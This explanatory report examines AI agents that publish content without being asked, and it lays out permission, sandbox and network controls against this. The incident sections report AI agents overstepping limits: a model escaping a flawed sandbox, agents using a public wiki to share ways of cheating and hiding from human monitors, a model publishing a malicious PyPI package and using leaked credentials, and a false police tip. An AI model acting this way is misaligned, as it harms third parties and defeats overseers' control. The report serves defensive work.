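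The model was working in a sandbox meant to block outside access, but after about an hour it found a flaw that let it get around the restriction. Earlier models had given up on the pull request. A flawed sandbox can thus appear sound as long as the models inside it give up early, and a customer who upgrades to a more persistent model is also testing its old restrictions harder.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions, which cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, cite it. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made one of these submissions while the company Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the contest. It had read the pull request, built on the method that had leaked from OpenAI, and credited the source. The contest is friendly and the leak did little harm, but a customer's unreleased code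 could spread in the same way.

OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026. At least several weeks earlier, after the pull request, it had paused the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. The safeguards include a monitor that follows a task from start to finish and can pause it. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention since.

### Thousands of edits on a German wiki

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had given the agents web access only for reading, but anyone can edit DseWiki. The read-only rule failed because an agent can submit edits through the same web access it uses to read pages.

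The agents used the wiki as a message board for their assigned tasks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they swapped answers and tips on how to cheat, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide from human monitors. Nolan describes the tasks as evaluations, but The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* reports that the researchers who reconstructed the messages could not tell whether the tasks were evaluations or training.

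Published totals for these posts differ, largely because they count different things. Nolan reports "more than 15,000" edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki. The Rundown's figure of roughly 18,000 covers posts "principally" on DseWiki, so it includes some from elsewhere. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about "nearly 20,000" messages on public websites. The figures are compatible, and the two lowest may differ because of rounding or what counts as a post.

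A moderator of the wiki was the first to notice the agents' activity. The Rundown dates the first successful edit to 24 May and the start of mass coordination to 16 June. On 19 June, one agent warned the others that a moderator was deleting pages, and agents set up backup pages. The moderator had therefore reacted within about three days of the start of mass coordination, but couldn't stop it alone. The activity ended abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found it and shut the agents down.

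Researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, found the edits in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters first reported them on 4 September, almost 15 weeks after the first edit. The researchers had good circumstantial evidence of who was responsible. About half the usernames referred to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

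OpenAI at first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and it denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. It also disputed an outside researcher's description of the activity as attempted hacking. The next day it acknowledged what it now calls the "wiki incident" and admitted that it had not disclosed it. It said this was because the edits did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

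OpenAI has a point about security, because posting on a wiki that is open to everyone doesn't involve a break-in. But most other unrequested posts don't either, so if a developer discloses only security incidents, customers won't hear about an agent that leaves comments where it shouldn't. OpenAI promised criteria for reporting this lesser kind of misbehaviour and published a voluntary framework on 16 September.

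### More sites, found by outsiders

Volunteers started searching for other affected sites as soon as the wiki report came out. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them finding one after another. By 9 September they had found at least 12. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) lists close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics.

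An agent can publish text by requesting a web page, even if it never fills in a comment box or edits a page. In one reported case, agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university publishes statistics about its web traffic, so the agents' queries, along with one person's access key for a government crime database, ended up in a log that anyone could read.

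The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its records and announced on 5 October that it had found edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Almost all were on practice pages, which Wikipedia calls sandboxes. General readers would not have seen any of the edits, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). But Wikimedia called a few edits to the settings of a citation tool "potentially malicious".

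Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these bots. Wikimedia complained about the effort needed to trace the edits to their source and wants AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to review the activity, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

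### Files uploaded to finish a task

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six new case reports, two of which involve agents putting files on the public internet. The agents were doing ordinary tasks, so these two cases may be closer to a customer's everyday experience than a swarm of agents on a wiki.

In the first case, someone asked an unreleased model for the names and identification numbers of lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the correct answer using Python, but it also had to cite a web source and had no suitable page. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the model uploaded its own file to the internet and listed that as the source, without being asked to post anything and without telling the user.

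Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the date of discovery. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that a citation upload occurred in October 2025, during a test of a model's ability to cite public data. The two outlets are almost certainly describing the same case, which would mean OpenAI discovered the upload about seven months later.

In the second case, from April 2026, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files. The agents struggled to pass files to one another, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. The restriction failed because it was only an instruction, and the agents could still reach a public file-sharing site. A company whose agents work on client spreadsheets could easily give them the same instruction and assume it was enough.

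### A package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the case on 30 July, along with two others in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

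The test, built by an outside partner, was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The test was supposed to match that description, but someone had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet.

Mythos 5 had no PyPI account, so it registered one itself, although customers usually expect to control which accounts an agent uses. It then published three versions of a package, which fifteen systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, and the model used them to get into a security company's database.

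Anthropic discovered the upload later, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed another incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real, and reruns of the scenario supported that conclusion. The company admits that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Customers should be equally careful with an agent's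 own explanation of why it posted something.

The case is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this, because Anthropic had asked the model to carry out a simulated cyberattack and had removed the cyber safeguards used in its released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during an internal Anthropic exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its instructions failed to prevent this because they barred creating accounts, logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

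Of Anthropic's cases, this one is the closest to what a customer might experience. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and it could fill in a public form without defeating any security. A sensible customer might also write similar instructions. Someone who bars an agent from logging in and sharing personal data has probably thought about privacy and account security, but may not have considered that the agent could make up a murder tip.

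The last control that worked was the police site's own, which marked the tip as spam. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, 12 weeks after the model sent the tip. Fortune and The Business Times reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the case "unacceptable".

Anthropic's October report described other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

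That went further than Anthropic's changes in August. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the police tip, because a model that submits a form on a website it is supposed to visit has neither escaped nor gained unexpected access. Cutting off the live internet would have stopped the tip, but it would also have ruled out any test that needs real websites. Most customers who use a browser agent can't cut off the internet, because the agent needs live websites to do its work.

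### Which control was missing or failed

The table leaves out TomWikiAssist, whose operator steered it, and the scattered edits that outsiders found on other sites.

| Case | Who ran the agent | Missing or failed control | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the matplotlib maintainer | Anonymous individual | Nobody had to approve posts | The target, the same day |
| GitHub pull request | OpenAI | A sandbox with a flaw | OpenAI, quickly |
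| DseWiki edits | OpenAI | Read-only access that still allowed writing | A moderator, within days of the surge |
| File uploaded as a citation | OpenAI | No effective check on uploads | OpenAI, apparently after about seven months |
| Workbook files | OpenAI | An instruction without an effective block behind it | OpenAI, which reported it five months later |
| PyPI package | Anthropic | A test left connected to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, in a later search of transcripts |
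| False police tip | Anthropic | Instructions that did not mention forms | Anthropic, after about two months |

Instructions did not prevent these posts. OpenAI had clearly told one model to use only Slack and a group of agents to use only local files, but both times something ended up on the public internet. In the case of the police tip, the wording of the instructions did not rule it out. A customer could add a sentence forbidding such tips, but would have to think of each kind of post in advance.

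Hard limits also failed, for more ordinary reasons. The NanoGPT sandbox had a bug, and the PyPI test was connected to a network it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Engineers can find and fix such faults, but someone has to check that the limit is in place rather than rely on the test environment's label, which was wrong.

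Withholding accounts would not have been enough either. The model in the PyPI case registered its own account, and anyone can edit DseWiki. Withholding accounts works best on a site like GitHub, where commenting requires a valid token, and gives little protection on sites that let anyone post.

Outsiders often discovered these incidents or were the first to make them public. Shambaugh, the DseWiki moderator and the Nightingale researchers had none of the agents' logs. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, another software repository, only after third parties had reported them. A post on a busy page may get a complaint the same day, but a file on an obscure hosting site might go unnoticed until somebody reads the transcripts.

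### Why the cases give no failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen, so after the police tip, Anthropic could not honestly promise that Claude never submits a form without being asked. The cases also show customers which restrictions to test, but not how likely their own agent is to make an unrequested post, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks went without incident.

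OpenAI says its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It describes them as an initial set, not a complete list. Whether six cases are alarming or reassuring depends on how many tasks the agents carried out.

Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but the resulting rate of about one in 120 million is not a good estimate of how often agents post without being asked. The first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Agents can't post without internet access, so including the other 98% makes the rate look much too low. Anthropic was also looking for cases similar in severity to break-ins at real companies, so it would not have counted a clumsy comment on a GitHub issue.

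Customer cases probably go unreported more often than developer cases. A comment from a customer's agent usually appears under the customer's name, so readers may assume that a person wrote it. If the customer notices, it can apologise and delete the comment, and it has good reason not to publicise what happened. Hundreds of such posts could exist without any news coverage. Shambaugh's case became famous partly because the agent attacked someone who understood agents, kept a blog and had time to investigate.

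The developers' cases may exaggerate the risk for customers in other ways. The NanoGPT case involved an unreleased model built to keep trying for hours or days. Anthropic calculates that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which screen an agent's actions in the released product, would have blocked two of the three main incidents it studied. But a customer may grant permissions that no developer would allow in a test, as Rathbun's operator did.

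These biases have opposite effects, and the cases don't show which is larger. To measure the rate for its own agent, a customer would have to count the agent's tasks and check what each one published, including those that drew no complaint.

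## Permission limits: which tools and accounts an agent can use

Even if a customer cannot measure how often its agent will post without being asked, it can remove the agent's means of posting. Permission scoping means giving an agent only the tools, accounts and rights its task needs. This guards against both misread instructions and prompt injections, but only on the routes it covers, and most agents have several routes to a public website.

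### Four ways to narrow an agent's permissions

The simplest limit is to give the agent no tools that can create or change content. In the PDF example, the company could have switched off the GitHub connector's ability to create comments. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes GitHub's own system for running agents, gives an example of an allowlist that lets the agent read issues, list code changes and search code. The software blocks every other tool.

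Withholding a posting tool does little if the agent can still post the same comment through a terminal or a logged-in browser. Read-only tools also send data out, since a search query goes to the search company. If an agent searches for a full error message, and the message includes a file path containing a client's name, the search company receives that name. OpenAI warns builders that a model may send a connected tool more data than the user expected, even when no attacker is involved.

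Limiting the account's permissions is a stronger control than limiting the agent's tools, because the website enforces the limit. GitHub rejects a comment made with a read-only token, whether the request comes from the connector, the terminal or a script the agent wrote. GitHub also has separate permissions for code, issues, pull requests and discussions, so a company could let an agent propose code changes in its own projects without letting it join discussions.

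A token's permission limits apply only to that token, and the agent may find another one. An engineer's laptop often holds several logins, and an agent with terminal access can use any it can read. Running the agent under a separate account on a separate machine avoids this. GitLab (2026), a code-hosting service, gives each of its scheduled agents a dedicated service account (an account for a program rather than a person) with its own permissions.

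A customer can also keep a write tool but restrict the values it accepts. The tool might send email only to addresses at the company's domain, or post only in one Slack channel. The software checks each proposed action against the rule and refuses any that don't match, whatever reason the agent gives. But the rule restricts only the tool it is attached to, so a limit on Slack posts would not have stopped OpenAI's NanoGPT model from opening its pull request on GitHub. The rule also doesn't control what the agent writes. An agent limited to one channel can still post a client's name there, which matters if outside contractors read the channel.

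Finally, the software can keep credentials away from the agent. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT's app system stores the login credentials, uses them to create short-lived access tokens and never puts them in the model's prompt. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar design for its agents, in which only a gateway running in its own container (an isolated compartment on the machine) holds the credentials for connected tools. The gateway makes calls at the agent's request without passing it the credentials.

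Keeping the token in a gateway, where the agent can't read it, closes much of the gap left by removing tools. The agent can't use the token from the terminal or paste it into a public comment by mistake. A short lifetime limits the damage if the token does leak. But the agent can still use the account through its remaining tools, and if one of them creates comments, the gateway will supply the credential and the comment will appear. Even a ten-minute expiry time doesn't prevent this, because the agent can post a comment in a second.

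### Who sets the limits on OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI's workspace agents combine most of these limits. A company's staff build these agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues, who can run them in ChatGPT or Slack. The agents can also run on a schedule.

Administrators first choose which supported read and write actions to enable for each connected app, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Agent builders can then use write actions only through enabled apps and tools, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). If an administrator disables comments in the GitHub app, therefore, no agent can use the app to comment.

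An app update may add actions the administrator never reviewed. A separate setting lets the administrator enable all new actions, only those that read, or none. If all are enabled, an update could give the agent a new way to post. Choosing none doesn't turn off actions that are already enabled. For some apps, OpenAI offers no control over individual actions, so the administrator must allow or refuse the whole app.

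Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while Enterprise and Edu workspaces generally start with new apps off. Smaller companies therefore start with more open settings, though they are less likely to have someone whose job is to check them.

Builders then set the approval rules for each agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* gives "Always ask" as the default for write actions, so a person must approve each one during a run. Depending on the app, a builder can change this to "Never ask" or choose which write actions need approval. Builders have an obvious reason to change the default for a scheduled agent, because there may be nobody available to respond when it runs. Such an agent may therefore have no approval step.

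An administrator could easily misjudge which approval rule applies to an agent. ChatGPT's workspace-wide app permissions, such as "Always ask" and "Allow low-risk actions", apply to ordinary conversations, while workspace agents use the settings their builders chose. OpenAI says those settings "remain subject to workspace policies", but doesn't specify there which policies could override a builder's "Never ask". An administrator who wants to be certain that no agent comments on GitHub should disable the comment action, then test whether an agent can still use it.

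Administrators can restrict values for the whole workspace, and builders can add restrictions for a single agent. A builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. The review matters because "only email our customers" could become a rule about the wrong list of addresses. The rules apply only to what the agent asks an app to do. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but the app can still return an email containing that word in response to another search.

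An agent may also have more than one builder, because its owner can let a colleague or an entire group edit it. Editors can configure supported apps and publish new versions, and people who join the group later get the same access automatically. A company should therefore not assume that the settings it approved are still in use.

### Shared connections

For each app, a workspace agent can use either the account of the person running it or an "agent-owned" account shared by everyone who runs the agent. If the agent uses the person's own account, someone who isn't allowed to comment on a project can't make the agent comment there. An agent-owned account removes this protection, because everyone who runs the agent acts with that account's permissions.

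Suppose the engineer in the PDF example builds a bug-research agent, connects it to a personal GitHub login and shares it with the company. A colleague in sales asks it why a customer's invoice won't print. The agent finds the thread and posts a comment under the engineer's name. The engineer might not know that anyone had used the agent, and the colleague might not have realized it could post.

OpenAI warns about this and recommends using a service account with only the access the agent needs. The comment would then no longer carry the engineer's name, and the agent might not have permission to post it. But a shared account tends to accumulate permissions. If five colleagues use one agent for five kinds of work, its account needs enough access for all five, and every run has all of that access.

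OpenAI requires shared connections for every app an agent uses in Slack, because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. The builder can set the agent to respond to every message in a channel, not only those that mention it. A passing complaint about a crash could then start a run under the shared account.

GitLab's own Slack agent instead runs each request with the permissions of the person who sent it. This is easier for GitLab, which has to match Slack users to accounts on only one service, while OpenAI's agents connect to dozens. Still, customers can reasonably ask other vendors whether they can do the same. Until vendors offer this, an administrator can restrict who may publish agents with shared connections, since OpenAI makes publishing them a separate permission.

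### What a tool's label can tell the harness

An administrator deciding which actions to allow needs to know which ones write data. For tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, labels from the tool's maker provide part of this information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes four yes-or-no labels and what software should assume when one is missing. The last column applies these labels to a tool that comments on public GitHub threads.

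| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing | GitHub comment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| Destructive | A change may delete or overwrite something | Yes | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No, a second call posts a second comment |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Yes |

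The defaults are cautious, but the "destructive" label fits public posts badly. A tool that posts comments only adds content, so its developer can honestly label it non-destructive, as the Model Context Protocol blog advises for additions. Software most often uses the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Software that asks before using destructive tools but not read-only ones still has to decide how to handle tools that are neither, which include most tools for posting in public. A customer worried about posts should want the software to ask for confirmation whenever a tool is open-world and not read-only.

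App stores use the labels when they review submissions. In late 2025, OpenAI's submission guidelines for ChatGPT apps and Anthropic's directory of connectors both required developers to label their tools. OpenAI's guidelines listed missing or incorrect labels as a common reason for rejection. A label is more trustworthy when a reviewer has compared it with the tool's behaviour. But the tool usually runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can change what it does after the review. OpenAI does not verify custom apps that a company adds for itself.

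A label is only a statement by the tool's maker. A malicious maker can label a tool read-only and have it publish everything it receives, and a careless one can do the same by copying labels from another tool. The harness can't detect a false label, just as it couldn't detect that "save a note" was connected to a public wiki. For this reason, the protocol calls the labels hints and tells software makers to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server supplying them. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

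Accurate labels also have no effect if the harness ignores them. Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, written for companies that build tools for its platform, warns that not all client software reads or follows them. The Model Context Protocol blog reported in March that no client displayed them in its approval prompts. The closest example of practical use it found was a read-only mode in GitHub's own tool server, which about 17% of users had switched on.

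Labeling tools one at a time also misses risks that come from combinations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. He had attackers in mind, but an agent with all three can also leak data without one. The agent in the PDF example had the client's name in an error message, a thread written by strangers, and a comment tool.

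Software could use labels to restrict how tools are combined, for instance by blocking open-world tools once an agent has read private data. This rule would have stopped the PDF comment, but it would also stop nearly every other comment by a coding agent, because such agents usually start by reading the company's private code. Developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction, according to the blog, and would probably turn the rule off.

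### Separating the draft from the post

Another approach lets the agent write any text but gives permission to publish to something else. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action and privileged access in a single loop. Splitting the loop keeps permission to publish away from the part that reads strangers' text.

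GitHub Agentic Workflows is the best-documented example. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs in a software project. It became generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub designed it assuming that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

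The agent runs first, with read-only permission. To comment, it sends a structured request to a component called "safe outputs", which stores the request without publishing it. Once the agent has finished, software checks the stored requests against the project's limits on the type and number of posts. It can also remove web links and anything that looks like a password or token. A second AI model then checks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it finds any, the whole run fails. If it finds none, a separate job with only the write permission it needs creates the comment.

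GitHub's *Safe Outputs* requires a project to enable each type of output, and by default allows one comment, one new issue and one pull request per run. The agent can comment only on the item that triggered the run, unless the project changes that default. An agent started by a bug report in the invoicing company's own project could therefore answer that report but not join the library's public thread, unless somebody had configured it to write to other projects. Everything the agent posts includes a hidden marker naming the workflow that made it, so a company that finds one bad comment can search for the rest.

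A limit on comments per run does not cap the daily total. A workflow limited to one comment per run can still post 96 comments a day if it runs every 15 minutes.

More importantly, the separate job publishes the draft automatically once the checks have passed, without requiring anyone to read it, so an unrequested but harmless-looking comment will go out if the project allows comments. The checks also differ in strength. The cap on the number of comments is a hard limit, but the AI model that looks for threats can miss them. The client's name in the PDF comment was part of an ordinary file path, which a password filter isn't designed to remove. Rojas notes that a project can require a human reviewer before any job that writes. With that setting, the agent's comments remain drafts until a person approves them.

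Customers can also bypass these protections. In strict mode, GitHub's software won't prepare a workflow that gives the agent write permission. But a project can grant direct write permissions or add custom jobs, and the protections don't cover these, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). Saying that a project uses safe outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that all its writes are protected, and someone has to read the configuration to find out.

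An agent's read access should be limited too. Levi reports in *GitLost* that the security company Noma found a way for an outsider to extract data from an organisation's private projects by posting an issue in one of its public ones. An agent that answers the public should not be able to read private projects, because anything it can read might end up in what it writes.

### Research systems that check every action

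GitHub's rules cover the kind and number of posts. Researchers have built systems with more precise rules, which can consider where a piece of information came from.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. The second extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the software checks this record against a policy and blocks any call that would break the policy.

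For the PDF task, the first model would write its plan before either model had read the thread. The maintainer's request for version numbers would reach only the second model, which can't act on it. This would help against innocent text as much as against an attack. A policy could also bar sending output from the company's terminal to outsiders, which would have kept the client's name out of any comment. But the first model might still include a comment meant to be helpful in its plan, based on the request alone, and CaMeL would let the agent post it if the policy allowed comments.

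The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as email, banking and travel, some with malicious instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. That seven-point drop is modest for an assistant that handles email. It might be larger for an agent researching a software fault, because the next step often depends on what the agent has just read and can't be planned in advance.

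Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues also introduced in 2025, keeps the ordinary loop but uses software to check each tool call against rules before it runs. A rule might allow an email tool only for certain recipients or forbid payments above a certain amount. In the first version of the paper, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later revision reported 0% with little loss of usefulness.

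That zero covers only attacks in a test. The agents may still have made unrequested posts, because AgentDojo measures whether an attacker gets what they want and doesn't count overreach. Someone also has to write the rules. Shi and colleagues showed that a language model can draft them for each task. This saves work but brings back some of the uncertainty, because a model that misunderstands the task may write a rule that allows too much. Both systems enforce a policy reliably, but the customer still has to decide what it should be.

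### The bug-research agent under three sets of permissions

Suppose the invoicing company tries three setups for its bug-research agent. In the first, the agent has a GitHub token with all the engineer's rights. In the second, the token can only read. In the third, the agent has no token that can write, but it can use a tool to save a draft comment, which the engineer can publish or delete. In all three, the agent runs on the engineer's laptop with a terminal and unrestricted internet access.

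| Possible post | Full token | Read-only token | Draft-only tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the library's thread | Yes | No | Only if the engineer publishes it |
| New issue or pull request in a stranger's project | Yes | No | Only if the tool accepts such drafts and the engineer publishes one |
| Private company code made public on GitHub | Yes, if the engineer administers the project | No | No |
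| GitHub comment using another login found on the laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit to a wiki that anyone can change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File on an upload site that needs no account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact form or police tip line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post from an account the agent registers itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full token is hard to justify because the engineer's question requires only reading, while the token also lets the agent publish the company's own code. A read-only token prevents the most likely mistakes with almost no drawback. The agent may not need a token at all, because anyone can read a public GitHub thread without logging in, although GitHub allows fewer automated requests without a login.

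The draft-only tool is better for a company that sometimes wants to comment. The maintainers might benefit from the version number and error output, and the engineer can send these after removing the client's name. This works only if the engineer notices the name. The company also has to make sure the tool is the agent's only way to post on GitHub, which means moving the agent off a laptop that holds the engineer's other logins. That move would remove the fourth row of the table.

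The last four rows are the same in every column, so a better GitHub token would not have prevented any of those actions. Agents took all four in the reported cases. To block such posts, the company would have to control which sites the agent's computer can reach.

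## Sandboxes and network rules: which sites an agent can reach and write to

Restricting an agent's network access can block posts that a better GitHub token would not have prevented, such as those to a wiki, an upload site or a police tip line that accepts posts without a login. Network limits usually come as part of a sandbox. Codex and Claude Code both have one, but their default settings are very different, and customers can easily leave some network access open without noticing.

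### How a sandbox confines an agent

When the model outputs a terminal command, the harness runs it inside the sandbox, and the operating system blocks anything outside the sandbox's limits on files, programs and networks. The same limits apply to any program the command starts, so an agent cannot bypass them by putting a forbidden step in a script.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that commands in Codex can normally change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. A sandbox can also stop a command from giving itself more power over the machine. OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in sandboxes, removes administrator rights and blocks dangerous requests to the operating system, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. A sandboxed command often has no direct network connection. Its requests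 go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against the customer's rules and then forwards or refuses the request.

Limiting file access reduces what an agent can leak, but the network rule controls whether it can post. In the PDF example, the client's name appeared in the output of a command the agent had good reason to run, so no sensible file limit would have hidden it. Without a network connection, the terminal could not have sent the name anywhere.

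The rule covers only what runs inside the sandbox. Connected tools fall outside the Codex sandbox. Anthropic similarly warns that when Claude Code runs on a customer's own computer, its sandbox covers terminal commands but not connected tools or the built-in tool for fetching web pages. A company therefore has to limit the agent's tools as well as its network access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code's sandbox also cut permission prompts by 84%, because the operating system limits what commands can do and the agent can run most of them without asking the user.

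### Four network settings

The table applies four common settings to the invented company's bug-research agent. In this example, the agent has no connected tools, because it could use them to post under any of the settings.

| Setting | Work lost | Posts still possible |
|---|---|---|
| No internet | Reading the thread, searching for the error, downloading a newer version of the library | None |
| Cached pages only | Reading recent comments or pages missing from the index, downloading files | None, though the search provider receives the search terms |
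| Allowlist of sites | Following a link to a site nobody listed | Whatever the listed sites accept |
| Open access | None | Any kind |

An agent can work well without internet access when it already has everything it needs. Codex's cloud version partly meets this condition by running a setup script with internet access to install the software, after which the agent works offline. OpenAI removes any passwords or keys the customer supplied for setup before the agent starts. The agent could reproduce the PDF crash and test a repair this way, but it could not find the four strangers' reports of the same crash.

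With cached pages, the agent searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains and never contacts the websites. The agent might find the PDF thread but miss yesterday's comments. Cached text can still contain malicious instructions, so OpenAI tells customers to treat it as untrusted. When Codex runs on a customer's computer, it searches cached pages by default, but the default changes to live pages if the customer gives it full access to the machine.

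An allowlist lets the agent use live sites that somebody has approved. The engineer could list the library's documentation site and the registry that distributes it. Working out which sites a task needs may take trial and error, and the agent can't follow a useful link to a site that isn't on the list.

OpenAI's policy for its own staff restricts Codex to cached search, lets its commands reach a few expected sites, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). It also blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text. Employees cannot override the policy. Requiring approval for unfamiliar sites, instead of blocking them all, keeps the agent useful, but the protection then depends on the person or automated reviewer who decides.

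Open access doesn't keep an agent from doing its work, but it prevents almost no posts. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, a guide to the sandboxes where it hosts customers' agents, warns that an agent with open access can submit forms and create accounts on outside sites. Anthropic still blocks some sites for safety, but it tells customers that the blocklist doesn't limit what the agent does on other sites. Anthropic recommends open access only when an agent must reach sites that the customer can't list in advance.

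Research often fits that description, since nobody knows beforehand which page has the answer. But the agent doesn't need the same access for every step. For the PDF question, cached search with an offline terminal would be a sensible choice. The agent could probably find the thread and test the code, and the engineer could open the live page to check for newer comments.

### Requests that read and requests that write

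Some products can partly open a site to an agent by allowing only certain kinds of web request. Every request includes a method, a word that indicates its purpose. GET fetches a page, HEAD fetches information about a page, and OPTIONS checks which methods the site accepts. POST submits something, such as a comment or a completed form. PUT and PATCH change existing content, and DELETE removes it.

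OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an optional setting in Codex's cloud version that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. With this setting, the bug-research agent could read the GitHub thread, but the usual request for adding a comment would fail. By convention, these three methods don't change a site's content, but some websites let them do so. The setting therefore doesn't fully prevent an agent from writing to websites, as OpenAI's own agents showed on DseWiki.

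The setting can also block harmless requests. Some sites use POST for searches, and copying a project with Git usually involves a POST request even though it changes nothing on the site. Other services, such as those built on GraphQL, use the same method for reading and writing and specify the operation in the body of the message. OpenShell can check the operation in a GraphQL message.

The proxy has to read a request's method before it can apply such a rule, and encryption normally hides the method. OpenShell's proxy decrypts the traffic to inspect it. Claude Code's proxy does not do this by default, so it decides based on the site's name. It can allow or block GitHub, but it can't let a terminal command read a thread while stopping the same command from commenting.

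NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows how to let an agent read from GitHub without letting it write there. The sandbox starts with no permitted sites, so a request to fetch a random saying from GitHub fails. The user then adds a rule that lets one program make read requests to GitHub's API. The same request now succeeds, but an attempt to create an issue fails, and the log records the attempted method and address. A customer could test its own rules the same way before giving the agent any work.

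### Permitted sites that publish

An allowlist restricts where an agent can post, but many of the sites that coding agents need also let people publish. GitHub, for example, hosts both the code an agent has to read and the public threads where it might comment.

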